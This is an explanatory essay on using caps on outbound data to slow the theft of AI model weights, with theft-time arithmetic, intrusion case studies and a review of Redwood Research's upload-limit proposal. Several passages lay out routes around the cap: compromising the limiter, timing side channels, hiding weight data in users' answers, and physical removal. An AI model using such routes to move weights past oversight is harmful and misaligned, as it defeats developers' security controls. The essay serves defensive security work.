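# Capping outbound data to protect AI model weights while running large internal research workloads

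## How a cap on outbound data slows the theft of model weights

An egress cap is an enforced limit on how much data can leave a defined set of computers. An AI developer can put one around the machines that hold its models' weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. Weights fill terabytes, while the text a model writes is small, so a cap can leave plenty of room for the text and still make copying the weights very slow. The cap slows copying but does not prevent break-ins. A theft that would take about an hour over a fast data-centre connection can take months, during which the developer may find the intruder.

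The main point of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, is that model weights are so large that a limit on uploads might keep them in even after an attacker has taken complete control of the servers that run the model. Exfiltration is the unauthorised removal of data, in this case by a person or a state working over the network. Upload limits would protect few other secrets, because data such as a dissident's emails or a company's source code can leave a network quickly under almost any limit that still lets people work.

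### What a thief would be taking

A language model produces text by running its input through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by, called weights or parameters, are set during training and hold most of what the developer paid for. The program that does the arithmetic is short by comparison, and much of it is free. For example, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the page where the Chinese company Moonshot AI distributes one of its models, gives one command to install a public program called vLLM and another to start the model. Running a stolen secret model would take more work because its exact design would also be secret, but a thief inside the network could also take the code that describes the design, which is small.

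Once someone has stolen a model's weights, the developer cannot ban the thief or recall the copy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the company's safeguards against users who want its stronger models' help with a chemical or biological weapon. Classifiers check exchanges as they happen, further monitoring reviews them later, staff vet users who ask for exemptions, and the company fixes weaknesses as people find them. These safeguards work only when users reach the model through a service the developer controls, so they don't apply to a thief who runs the model elsewhere. The stolen model would still be trained to refuse certain requests, but a thief who has the weights can remove that behavior with further training. For this reason, Anthropic counts protection of the weights among its safeguards against misuse, as part of ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), the set of protections it activated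 in May 2025.

### How large the file is

The size of the file is the number of parameters times the bytes each one occupies. A parameter takes two bytes at 16-bit precision, one byte at 8-bit and half a byte at 4-bit. Developers choose lower precision to save memory and money, although it reduces accuracy somewhat. The same model can therefore exist as files of quite different sizes.

The best public measurements of weight file sizes come from companies that publish their weights. In July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, recorded 958.52 GB for Moonshot's Kimi K2, a model with one trillion parameters, or just under one byte per parameter. A year later, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave 1.56 TB for its successor, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, or about 0.56 bytes per parameter. The ratio fell because Moonshot releases Kimi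 K3's weights in a 4-bit format, according to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The parameter count nearly tripled, but the file grew by only about 63 percent. This trend is bad for defenders who rely on the file being large, because larger models may not have proportionally larger files.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). They would fill 5.6 TB at 16-bit precision and 1.4 TB at 4-bit precision. The model uses only about 104 billion of them at a time because it is a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each piece of text through a few specialised parts of the network. This reduces the computation needed to run the model, but a thief would still have to copy every part, since different pieces of text use different ones.

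Anthropic does not publish its parameter counts, but its Risk Report refers to "multi-terabyte model weights" when describing the company's limits on data leaving sensitive systems. A reasonable figure for calculations is 5 TB, which corresponds to five trillion parameters at one byte each, or ten trillion at half a byte. The same amount of plain English text would be about 1.25 trillion tokens, since a token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes, is about four characters, or roughly four bytes.

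### Where the cap sits, and how it counts

A cap needs a boundary around the computers that hold the weights, and the developer must know every connection that crosses it. Data leaving through the boundary is called egress, and data entering is called ingress. The developer can leave ingress uncapped because incoming questions and training documents carry nothing out, though the receiving computers send back short acknowledgements that count as egress. The limiter is the device or program that measures egress and stops it at the limit.

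The limit can be a rate, in bytes per second, or a quota, in bytes per day. A quota of 100 GB a day averages about 1.16 megabytes per second, and a theft of several terabytes would take about as long under the quota as under a rate limit of that speed. The two differ over short periods. The first 100 GB would take a full day under the rate limit, but on a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could use up the quota in 80 seconds and then wait for the next day's allowance. If the count resets at midnight, a thief who starts shortly before then could take 200 GB in under three minutes. The developer can prevent this by counting over the previous 24 hours instead.

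Ordinary work sends data in bursts, so a rate limit must be high enough for the busiest moments or it will slow them down. Suppose legitimate traffic averages 50 GB a day but peaks at ten times that rate. A rate limit that allows the peaks would also allow a thief sending data continuously to take 500 GB a day, enough to steal 5 TB of weights in 10 days. A daily quota of 100 GB would allow twice the average legitimate traffic, but the same theft would take at least 50 days. A developer can use both, with a quota to limit the daily total and a higher rate limit to restrict how much data can leave in any one minute.

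### The time a theft takes

The shortest possible time for a theft is

**T = S / (c × f × n × R)**

where

- S is the size of the weights;
- c is the thief's compression factor, the original size divided by the compressed size;
- f is the share of the cap that the thief can use;
- n is the number of separately capped sites that the thief controls;
- R is the cap at each site.

With c, f and n all equal to 1, the thief sends the file as it stands, has the entire allowance and works from one site. A connection of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 gigabytes per second, since a byte is eight bits. At that rate, sending 5,000 GB takes 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

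| Limit on egress | Equivalent steady rate | Time for 5 TB | Time for 1.56 TB (Kimi K3's files) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, on a 10-gigabit connection | 10 gigabits per second | 67 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 1 TB a day | 93 megabits per second | 5 days | 1.6 days |
| 100 GB a day | 9.3 megabits per second | 50 days | 16 days |
| 10 GB a day | 0.93 megabits per second | 500 days | 156 days |

The remaining factors can greatly lengthen or shorten these times. Compression shortens them. If c is 2, every time in the table halves, and experiments would be needed to find out how much further a thief could shrink the file. Access to a second site also shortens them, because developers run the same model in several places and a thief inside two of them can take half the file from each. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 4.6 as available through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as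 its own, which suggests that copies of those weights sit in data centres belonging to more than one company. A low cap at each site therefore protects the weights less than it appears to, because the time needed to steal them depends on the sum of the caps at the sites the thief has entered.

The share f helps the defender because legitimate traffic occupies part of the cap, and a thief who crowds it out causes failures that customers and staff will notice. The remaining space is the headroom that the developer has allowed above normal traffic for busy periods. If normal traffic fills half of a 100 GB daily quota, a thief who leaves that traffic alone has an f of 0.5 and needs 100 days to take the 5 TB. In an invented example that uses all the factors, c is 2, f is 0.25, n is 3, and the cap is 100 GB a day at each site. The thief then removes the equivalent of 150 GB of the original file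 per day and finishes in about 33 days.

### Why the thief's software makes no difference

A cap limits how many bytes can leave, whatever they contain, so a thief cannot get around it by encrypting or disguising the data. Those methods can defeat the many defences that inspect outgoing traffic for forbidden material. Even an intruder with full administrative control of every machine inside the boundary cannot push the outward flow above R. Compression reduces the amount of data the intruder has to send, but the formula already accounts for this.

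The bound rests on two conditions. The first is that the limiter is intact. If the intruder controls the device that does the counting, or an administrator account that can change its settings, R rises to whatever the cable can carry and the theft takes 67 minutes instead of 50 days. A limiter that runs as software on the servers it restricts is therefore nearly useless against a serious attacker. It belongs on separate equipment with separate credentials, and stronger designs build the limit into hardware. Redwood Research argues that counting is simple enough that a developer could build several independent monitors, some of them from components with a different manufacturing history in case one supplier's hardware contains a backdoor.

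The second condition is that data has no other route out. A forgotten maintenance line breaks the bound, and so does a storage service that machines inside the boundary can write to without passing through the limiter. The count must also cover everything that can carry information, including the addressing data attached to each message. Even the timing of messages can encode data, with a short pause for a zero and a long one for a one. Redwood Research expects that developers could keep such side channels negligible compared with the main flow, but the essay describes this as the judgement of someone who is not a security expert, and it would need testing on real equipment.

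### Fast grabs and slow thefts

A cap serves two purposes, and the much easier one is to stop a thief who copies the weights quickly without trying to hide. Without a cap, the copying can set off every alarm and still succeed if it finishes before anyone cuts the connection. Copying the 5 TB file takes 67 minutes, which may well be short enough in the middle of the night. Over a 60-hour weekend, the same connection could carry the file out 54 times. A cap of 100 GB a day would limit the weekend's total to 250 GB, or 5 percent of the file. A thief who uses the full allowance and ignores the alarms gets a small fragment and then loses access. The fragment has little value, because a model with most of its weights missing does not produce useful text.

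A thief can still take the weights slowly, but has to stay hidden for the whole of T. The time between a break-in and its discovery is called the dwell time, and a cap protects the weights only if T is longer than the dwell time. A slower theft can also go wrong in more ways, because over 50 days staff install updates, replace machines and read logs. Anthropic requires privileged cloud accounts to authenticate again every hour, so a thief who depended on such an account would have to do so about 1,200 times in that period. A thief who had planted software on the servers themselves might face far fewer renewals. Anthropic claims only that its bandwidth controls make large-scale exfiltration "more time-consuming and detectable".

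Hiding the theft also slows it. The thief could send the model fake requests and disguise the weights as answers, but a large volume of fake traffic over a long period is conspicuous. The thief could instead hide data in answers to real users, but Redwood Research points out that those users read the answers and will notice if the quality falls. Either way, the thief can probably use only a small part of the flow. If f is 0.1, the theft takes 500 days instead of 50.

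A cap can slow the theft so much that the model is outdated before the thief finishes copying it. If Kimi K3's weights had been secret, a thief copying the 1.56 TB file at 10 GB a day from the model's release date would have had about two thirds of it when Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro 101 days later. The thief could then finish copying the outdated model or start again on the new one.

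Rearranging the formula gives the cap that a developer needs, R = S / (c × f × n × T). For a 5 TB file, with the other factors at 1, a cap just under 5 TB a day makes the theft take more than a day, which is long enough for a security team that needs one day to respond to an obvious attack. If an intruder can stay hidden for 100 days, the cap must be below 50 GB a day. A developer might meet the first cap with hardly any disruption. Whether the second is practical depends on how much data the developer's customers and researchers need to send out. Both caps require someone to watch for theft, because a thief whom nobody is looking for can keep sending data until the whole file is out.

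### Routes that a cap leaves open

An attacker can get around a network limit by carrying the data out by hand. Five terabytes fit on one disk, and a person with access to the building can walk out with it in less time than any of the transfers above would take. Redwood Research also mentions drilling through the walls and hiding a device in the building during construction. It still considers a shift to physical methods a large gain, and against most attackers it surely is, because a group working from another country has to recruit or send someone who can be searched and arrested. The gain is smaller against a state with an intelligence service, and searches of staff and discarded equipment then become as important as the cap.

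A cap on outbound data from one cluster does not protect copies of the weights stored elsewhere. Developers save checkpoints during training, keep backups and move finished models from the training site to the data centres that serve customers. Anthropic partly addresses this with a separate control that prevents anyone from writing the weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter.

A thief can also exploit the model without taking the original file. They could use the stolen access to train a smaller model that imitates the large one, then take the smaller file. Redwood Research considers this hard to hide because it would occupy many of the developer's processors for a long time. Alternatively, the thief could run the original model on the developer's own machines, outside the developer's monitoring. Only the answers would then need to cross the boundary, and a cap that allows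 legitimate answers through would allow these through too. This is less serious than a stolen copy because the intruder loses the model when discovered, but by then it may have done the work the intruder wanted.

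## Past intrusions: how much data thieves took and how long they stayed

A cap that stretches a theft to 50 days does little good if the thief can stay inside the network for a year. Companies that investigate break-ins have published figures on how long intruders stayed and, more rarely, on how much they took. *APT1* (2013), by the American security company Mandiant, is one of the fullest accounts of a large, slow theft. Mandiant followed one group of intruders through the networks of 141 organisations from 2006 onwards. It concluded that the group, which it called APT1, was Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, based in Shanghai. China's defence ministry had called such accusations groundless a month before the report.

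### APT1 took 6.5 terabytes from one victim

APT1 usually got in by email. An employee opened a malicious file that seemed to come from a colleague, and the file installed a backdoor, a program that lets an outsider send commands to the machine. The intruders then compressed the documents they wanted into archives, sent the archives out and deleted them. They returned to steal more over months or years.

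The largest theft that Mandiant measured was 6.5 TB of compressed data, taken from a single organisation over ten months (about 304 days). That averages 21 GB a day, or roughly 2 megabits per second. The compressed size is the relevant one because a cap applies to the bytes that cross the boundary. At the same pace, stealing 5 TB of weights would take 234 days, and stealing the 1.56 TB of Kimi K3 would take 73 days.

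More than a decade ago, one group took more data from one victim than a 5 TB model occupies. A cap of 100 GB a day would have made almost no difference, since the thieves averaged about 21 GB a day. A cap of 10 GB a day would have stretched the same theft to 650 days. We can't infer from the average how fast the group could have gone, because it may have run out of files worth taking. But the average does suggest how much can leave unnoticed, since Mandiant found that victims' existing monitoring rarely recorded the theft of data.

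APT1 kept its access for 356 days on average. The average covers 91 of the 141 victims, because in the other cases the group still had access or Mandiant could not date its last activity. The longest stay was at least 1,764 days, or four years and ten months. Traces of a first break-in tend to disappear, so some stays were probably longer than the evidence showed.

The group did not work in each network every day, so a stay of 356 days does not mean 356 days of copying. But it could take its time with each victim. In January 2011 alone, it broke into at least 17 new organisations while still stealing from older victims. A group with that many operations loses little by letting one transfer run for months, unlike a criminal who needs to be paid soon.

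### Why the usual dwell-time figure is too low

The most widely quoted figure for dwell time comes from Mandiant's annual review of its investigations. The latest edition, *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), covers 2025 and gives a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. A developer defending against a state would be making a serious mistake to design for 14 days. That would allow a cap of 357 GB a day, at which a 5 TB file would take just over 14 days to get out.

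Much of the trouble with the median is that it mixes very different intruders. According to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), criminals seek immediate effect, while spies seek persistence. Many criminals also end their own stay by revealing themselves, which spies have no reason to do. In 44 percent of ransomware cases, where attackers typically lock a victim's files and demand payment, the victim learned of the break-in from the attackers. The median for espionage cases was 122 days, almost nine times the overall figure. It was the same for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get themselves hired and then work from the inside.

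Half of the espionage cases lasted at least 122 days. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a campaign by a suspected Chinese group against American technology companies, law firms and others. The group went undetected for 393 days on average. Investigators often could not tell how it had got in because the victims had already deleted the logs from the time of entry. Kutscher notes that companies commonly keep logs for 90 days.

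Statistics on how long intruders stayed leave out those nobody has found, because they have no discovery date. The Stack's *saas firms urged to threat hunt for brickstorm* quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, who expected many organisations that looked for the Brickstorm intruders to find that they had been inside for some time.

In the BRICKSTORM campaign, the intruders put their backdoor on network appliances and on the servers that manage virtual machines, where ordinary security software does not run and security teams seldom look. A limiter is itself a network appliance, so a developer who installs one and forgets about it has created the kind of machine this group prefers. Yoder and colleagues also recovered one copy of the backdoor that the intruders had installed after the victim began investigating them, and that was set to stay silent until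 a date months ahead. Dwell time ends at discovery, but a transfer can continue or restart until the defenders have removed every foothold.

These figures may be too pessimistic for a well-run AI developer. The BRICKSTORM group took selected material, such as particular people's mailboxes and archives of source code, and small thefts are easy to miss. A thief sending 5 TB through a cap has to use much of the allowance for months, at a boundary where the developer is already counting bytes. The thief also has to find the weights and gain access to them before copying can start, which takes up part of the stay. A developer who studies the counts should therefore catch a weight thief sooner than a law firm catches someone reading its email, though the published cases give no good basis for estimating how much sooner. A daily total for each machine takes only a few bytes, so the developer can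 keep years of counts, which should cover the whole theft. A slow leak that looks like noise in any one week may be plain over a year.

### Thefts from AI companies up to December 2026

No theft of a frontier model's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed by early December 2026. The closest case is a pair of break-ins in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. In the first, intruders used stolen internal credentials. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the company's inquiry found the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. The Chinese journalist 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, describes these models as unfinished weights. They belonged to Fireworks AI's customers, so the theft was much less serious than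 losing a leading developer's finished flagship model.

*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that in the second break-in, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider on 23 October, used it to reach Fireworks' development machines on the 24th, and ran their own job there. Fireworks detected them the same day, according to 杨, but they had already reached tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. A file count can't be converted into terabytes, so the case is little help in estimating how much data a thief can move in a day. It does show that intruders can get in through a supplier and that customer data can be exposed even when the victim responds within about a day.

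The Fireworks intruders were after money and may not have been much interested in the weights. The company linked the attack to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal the credentials for a model and resell access to it without taking the weights. Google's investigators, whose findings Greig summarises, saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day.

States and companies that want a rival's abilities can also use a cheaper method, distillation, in which they train one model on another's answers. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese AI companies of doing this to American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). The accusation covers six companies, and the targets were Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, 2026, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation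 Attacks*). An egress cap does not prevent distillation, because the answers leave the developer's network as ordinary service to a customer.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that nobody has stolen frontier weights. Most of APT1's victims had no record of what they lost, and a developer that did discover a theft might keep quiet. Developers' defences are not known to be strong either. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports assessments that placed OpenAI and Anthropic below the third of the five levels of protection defined by RAND, an American research organisation.

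### How long stolen weights stay useful

If a developer replaces its best model every 101 days (the gap between Kimi K3 and the weights of K3.1 Pro), a thief limited to less than about 49 GB a day can't finish copying a 5 TB file before the model is replaced.

An old version of a model is still worth stealing if it is better than anything the thief could build or download, so the useful life of the weights is roughly the thief's lag behind the developer. A company six months behind gains up to six months from a theft that finishes at once, but only two if the copying takes four months. At APT1's pace of 21 GB a day, a thief who is a year behind and starts copying on the day the weights exist would finish after 234 days and have 131 days of advantage left. With a cap of 10 GB a day, the advantage would be gone long before the copy was complete.

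Frequent releases do not by themselves shorten the useful life of stolen weights. If the developer and the thief both improve quickly, the lag between them may stay the same number of months, and each month may be worth more. The useful life also begins before the public release, because developers test a trained model before selling it, and a thief already inside their network can begin copying it then.

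The same reasoning applies to someone who wants help with a weapon and has no models of their own. A stolen model that can give this help can still give it after a better one appears. The theft stops mattering only when people can download an equally capable model for free and remove its refusals. That could take much longer than the gap between two releases if no free model has the dangerous ability yet.

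### The delay a cap must impose

A cap protects the weights if it makes the transfer take longer than the thief's stay or the weights' useful life, whichever is shorter. Rearranging the time formula gives the cap needed for each length of stay. The figures below assume a 5 TB file at one site and a thief who starts copying on the first day, sends the file uncompressed and uses the whole allowance.

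| Stay to outlast | Days | Cap for a 5 TB file |
|---|---|---|
| A fast grab over a long weekend | 3 | 1,667 GB a day |
| Median of all intrusions, 2025 | 14 | 357 GB a day |
| Median of espionage cases, 2025 | 122 | 41 GB a day |
| APT1, average | 356 | 14 GB a day |
| BRICKSTORM, average | 393 | 13 GB a day |
| APT1, longest known | 1,764 | 2.8 GB a day |

A delay of a few days is enough to stop a fast theft if someone is on duty to cut the connection. Without that delay, recent criminal attacks leave defenders little time. Often one group breaks in and passes its access to another that does the damage. Mandiant found that the median time for this hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, so a security team that waits for a minor alert to become a major one will usually be too late to stop the attack from starting. Even a cap as high as 1 TB a day would give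 the team five days before the whole file was gone.

Guarding against a patient state requires making the theft take four to thirteen months, which means capping outbound data at between 41 and 13 GB a day. A 41 GB cap is risky because half of the espionage intruders in Mandiant's cases stayed at least 122 days, about as long as the theft would take. A developer has less reason to plan for the longest APT1 stay, which lasted nearly five years, because many generations of models would pass in that time and the thief would very likely have something better than the stolen file. A delay of about a year covers the average long stay and removes the advantage that a thief a year behind the developer would gain from the weights.

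These caps are upper limits. If a thief can halve the size of the file, the developer must halve the cap to keep the same delay. For a delay of 393 days, that would leave a little over 6 GB a day for everything the model's users and researchers need to send out.

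## Greenblatt's 2024 proposal for an upload limit

Whether a developer can work within a few gigabytes a day depends mainly on how much text its models write. Ryan Greenblatt tried to estimate this in Redwood Research's February 2024 essay on upload limits, which was the first detailed public argument for capping outbound data to protect weights. He compared the size of a model with the size of all the text it would write while in service, and thought the two might be similar. If so, a thief who took over the whole outbound connection would need roughly as long to copy the weights as the developer expected to use them.

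The argument has four steps:

1. The servers that run a model send out little except the text it generates.
2. Over its lifetime, a developer's best model will process at most ten to a hundred times as many tokens as the developer used to train it, and possibly far fewer.
3. Under the "Chinchilla" rule, which takes its name from a 2022 DeepMind model, a developer trains a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. The parameters therefore number about one twentieth of the training tokens.
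4. The model's total output and the size of its weights may therefore be comparable.

This comparison also gives the length of a theft. Let r be the model's lifetime output divided by the size of its weights, both in bytes. Let L be its time in service and h the cap divided by average traffic. If the weights have size S, average traffic is rS/L and the cap is hrS/L, so a thief who uses the whole cap needs

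**T = L / (h × r)**

If a model is in service for 180 days and the cap is twice its average traffic, stealing the weights takes 90 days when r is 1 and less than one day when r is 100.

### What else leaves the servers

Engineers have to log in and manage the machines, but Greenblatt expects this traffic to be tiny in total. Training has different needs, so he suggests doing it in a separate data centre and physically carrying the finished weights to the servers that will run the model.

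The addressing and control data sent with the text is a bigger problem. A standard internet connection adds at least 40 bytes of it to each packet, and a token is only about four bytes. A service that sends each token as soon as the model writes it therefore uses 44 bytes to deliver four bytes of text, while one that sends ten tokens at a time uses 80 bytes to deliver 40. To reduce the overhead further, Greenblatt suggests putting the answers to about 128 queries into one message with a short shared label, which would probably require a purpose-built network protocol.

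The argument covers only text, and image output would undermine it. A one-megabyte image uses as much of a cap as 250,000 tokens of text. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that the company's Nano Banana models had generated more than 50 billion images. A developer could run its image models behind a separate boundary, but not if a single model produced both text and images. Google is moving toward such a model with Gemini Omni, which it designed to generate any kind of output, starting with video.

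### Why lifetime use should have a limit

Greenblatt's limit on lifetime use comes from an economic argument. If customers were going to run vastly more tokens through a model than the developer had used to train it, the developer should have spent more on training and offered them a better model.

Rough arithmetic supports this. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running the model takes about two. Processing as many tokens as the developer used in training therefore takes a third as much compute as the training did. If the model processes a hundred times as many tokens, running it takes about 33 times as much compute as training it. The developer could train the same model for twice as long and add only about 3 percent to the total compute.

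But a developer who does this is no longer following the Chinchilla rule. The developer has spent the extra money on more training tokens and not on more parameters, so the file is no larger. A developer who expects heavy use also has a reason to keep the model small, because every parameter adds to the cost of every token. At 200 training tokens per parameter instead of 20, the weights are ten times smaller relative to the training data, and r is ten times higher for the same multiple of training tokens. In a reply to a reader, Greenblatt accepted that the argument needs developers to stay fairly close to the Chinchilla rule, and thought that departures from the rule might weaken it by an order of magnitude or so.

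### How the ratio comes out in bytes

Even if developers follow the rule exactly, a model's output is much larger relative to its weights than "comparable" suggests. A model that writes as many tokens as it was trained on writes 20 tokens per parameter. A token of plain text takes four bytes and a parameter takes about one, so the output is about 80 times the size of the weights.

The table below applies the formula to a range of cases, assuming 180 days in service and a cap of twice the average traffic. The last two columns use Greenblatt's most optimistic assumption, that the developer can compress its output to 0.1 bit per token.

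| Tokens written, as a multiple of training tokens | r, plain text | Time to copy the weights | r, at 0.1 bit per token | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 4 | 23 days | 0.0125 | 7,200 days |
| 1 | 80 | 27 hours | 0.25 | 360 days |
| 10 | 800 | 2.7 hours | 2.5 | 36 days |
| 100 | 8,000 | 16 minutes | 25 | 3.6 days |

Without compression, a cap delays the thief by more than about a day only if the model writes less than it read in training. With the hoped-for compression, the delay is about a year if the model writes as much as it read, but only a few days if its output is at the top of Greenblatt's range. Greenblatt is more cautious in the essay's summary than in its central argument, writing that output will probably exceed the size of the weights by no more than a few orders of magnitude. That describes the table fairly, but a difference of a few orders of magnitude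 is enough to shorten the delay from months to minutes.

### Factors that raise or lower the output

The limit of ten to a hundred times covers all the tokens a model processes, and most of those are probably tokens it reads. For example, a request to summarize a long report contains far more text than the summary. The prompt does not have to leave the servers again, so a model that writes one in ten of the tokens it processes is one row higher in the table than its total use would suggest.

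Greenblatt also expects mixture-of-experts models to help, because they may have more parameters for the same amount of training. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's newer version of Kimi K3, uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time. At twenty training tokens for each parameter in use, it would be trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens, fewer than its total parameters, though Moonshot may well have trained it for much longer.

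Some of what a model writes can also stay inside. A developer can have it write several answers and send out only the best. Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users often don't need to see it. If a model writes nine tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer, keeping the reasoning inside cuts the outbound text tenfold. The servers have to store the withheld text, though, because the model may need it later and the developer may want to inspect it.

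Greenblatt also suggests that a developer could regularly shuffle the neurons within each layer of a model, which would make a thief send more data. Shuffling doesn't affect what the model does as long as the connections move with the neurons, but pieces copied before and after a shuffle would not fit together. The thief could put the neurons back into a standard order before sending each piece, but Greenblatt thinks this might be hard to do without attracting attention.

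The scheme works worst for small, cheap, heavily used models, because they generate a lot of text relative to the size of their weights. Greenblatt's example is GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI probably trained on far more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends, to make it cheaper to run. The theft of such models would also be less dangerous, although Greenblatt thought protecting them might still matter somewhat.

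### The estimate for GPT-6

An appendix to the essay applies the argument to GPT-6, which was then two generations away. Greenblatt assumed that GPT-4's weights compress to about 1 TB and that each generation is trained with 100 times as much compute as the one before. Under the Chinchilla rule, each generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training tokens, so GPT-6's weights would take up 100 TB.

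To estimate the output, Greenblatt imagined GPT-6 writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the world's eight billion people. Those 800 trillion tokens would take up 10 TB if compressed to 0.1 bit each, a tenth of the size of the weights. At 1 bit each, they would take up 100 TB, as much as the weights. A small experiment in the essay got below 1 bit per token, but Greenblatt thought 0.1 bit unlikely without further measures.

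Greenblatt later checked the estimate against real use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. If GPT-4 generated a tenth of them, it produced about 2 trillion tokens in six months. Tenfold growth with each generation would give 200 trillion tokens for GPT-6, within a factor of four of the number in the imagined books.

### Public token volumes since then

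Companies have since published much larger numbers. According to Pichai, Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in 2024, about 480 trillion in 2025 and more than 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, a 330-fold rise in two years. Those totals cover all of Google's products. Google put customers' direct use of its models through APIs, the interfaces that let outside programs call a model, at 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that it had reached nearly 32 billion by October 2026.

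OpenAI's APIs processed more than 15 billion tokens a minute in March 2026, excluding ChatGPT, according to The Stack. EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026) reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, handled 137 trillion tokens a week in early September, 20 times its level at the start of the year. China's total passed 500 trillion tokens a day by June (TechNode, *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows*, 2026).

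These figures mix tokens that models read with tokens they write, and the companies don't publish the split. The last column below assumes that models write a tenth of the tokens and that each token they write is four bytes.

| Service | Date | Tokens processed per day | Output per day as plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | May 2024 | 0.3 trillion | 0.13 TB |
| Google, all products | May 2025 | 16 trillion | 6.4 TB |
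| Google, all products | May 2026 | 107 trillion | 43 TB |
| Google, APIs only | October 2026 | 46 trillion | 18 TB |
| OpenAI, APIs only | March 2026 | 22 trillion | 8.6 TB |
| OpenRouter | September 2026 | 20 trillion | 7.8 TB |

The Decoder argued in 2025 that Google's totals mostly measure computing effort and are a poor measure of real use. This favors a cap, because reading prompts and hidden reasoning produce no data that has to leave, so the last column may be too high.

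Greenblatt's limit on lifetime use is fairly consistent with these volumes. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with five trillion parameters would train on 100 trillion tokens. Over 180 days, OpenAI's APIs would process 39 times that many tokens at the March rate, and Google's would process 83 times that many at the October rate. Both totals cover several models, so each company's best model would process fewer.

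Greenblatt's estimate for GPT-6 was about right on output but probably too high on model size. At the March rate, OpenAI's APIs would generate about 390 trillion tokens in 180 days, which is between Greenblatt's figures of 200 and 800 trillion. The size of GPT-6 is not public, but Greenblatt's figure of 100 TB is 64 times the size of Kimi K3's files and 20 times the 5 TB that seems reasonable for a leading model. With 5 TB of weights and output at 0.1 bit per token, r is almost exactly 1, compared with 0.1 in Greenblatt's estimate. OpenAI's API traffic would then be 27 GB a day, and if the cap were twice that, a thief using all of it would need 93 days to steal the weights. The theft would take nine days at 1 bit per token and about seven hours with plain text.

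A developer's most valuable model may generate only a small part of the total output. If its share is a tenth, as Greenblatt assumed for GPT-4, those times become 926 days, 93 days and just under three days. Dividing the traffic among several sites helps in the same way, as long as the thief controls only one of them.

Defense is getting harder. Google's API volume grew more than fourfold in about a year, while Moonshot's largest published file grew by 63 percent between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. If both rates are typical, r nearly triples every year unless developers compress more or send out a smaller share of their models' output.

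High volume also gives a thief more places to hide data. One reader of the essay imagined a thief hiding 128 bytes in each user session. A 640 GB model would take about 500 months to leak at 10 million sessions a month, but only five months at a billion. The Gemini app now has more than a billion users a month. If each held one session a day, this method would leak 5 TB in 39 days. The thief would need to control every site that serves those users and evade any checks for data hidden in the answers.

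### Greenblatt's odds and later doubts

Greenblatt estimated about a 25 percent chance that a developer could use the scheme to rule out network theft fairly cheaply, so that a thief would have to defeat the building's physical security. Greenblatt was more confident, at about 60 percent, that serious work on compressing output and restricting uploads would be a useful defence even without a strong guarantee. Greenblatt had spent 30 to 50 hours thinking about the idea and had not asked experts to review the essay.

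The later token volumes are consistent with the gap between the two numbers. A useful delay requires much less than a guarantee, which requires either compressing output to a small fraction of a bit per token or a model that few people use. On the assumptions above, a cap on uncompressed output from OpenAI's best model would lengthen a theft from 67 minutes to nearly three days, enough time for someone to notice and cut the connection.

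Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic after OpenAI introduced small reasoning models. In a comment under the essay, Greenblatt guessed that one of them, o1-mini, had perhaps 100 billion parameters in total, based on its speed, but stressed very low confidence in the figure. At one byte per parameter, the weights would take up 100 GB. A cap that stretched the theft of 5 TB of weights to 50 days would let a thief take these in one day. Reasoning models also use more computing power on each answer, which gives developers a reason to keep them small.

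In the same comment, Greenblatt gave a reason not to revise the odds too far. Much of the extra computing goes into reasoning that users don't need to receive, and he thought that o1 and o3 probably used more computing than the original GPT-4 for each token that reached the user. The move towards small models has also not continued everywhere, as Moonshot's flagship model grew from one trillion parameters to 2.8 trillion in a year.

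### Employees who download results and logs

A reader who had once worked at a defence contractor raised a different problem. Even if the weights never reach employees' laptops, a lot of other data might. An employee might run automated tests of the model on a huge number of questions, then download all the answers to analyse them, or download the server logs. A cap low enough to protect the weights could stop this work.

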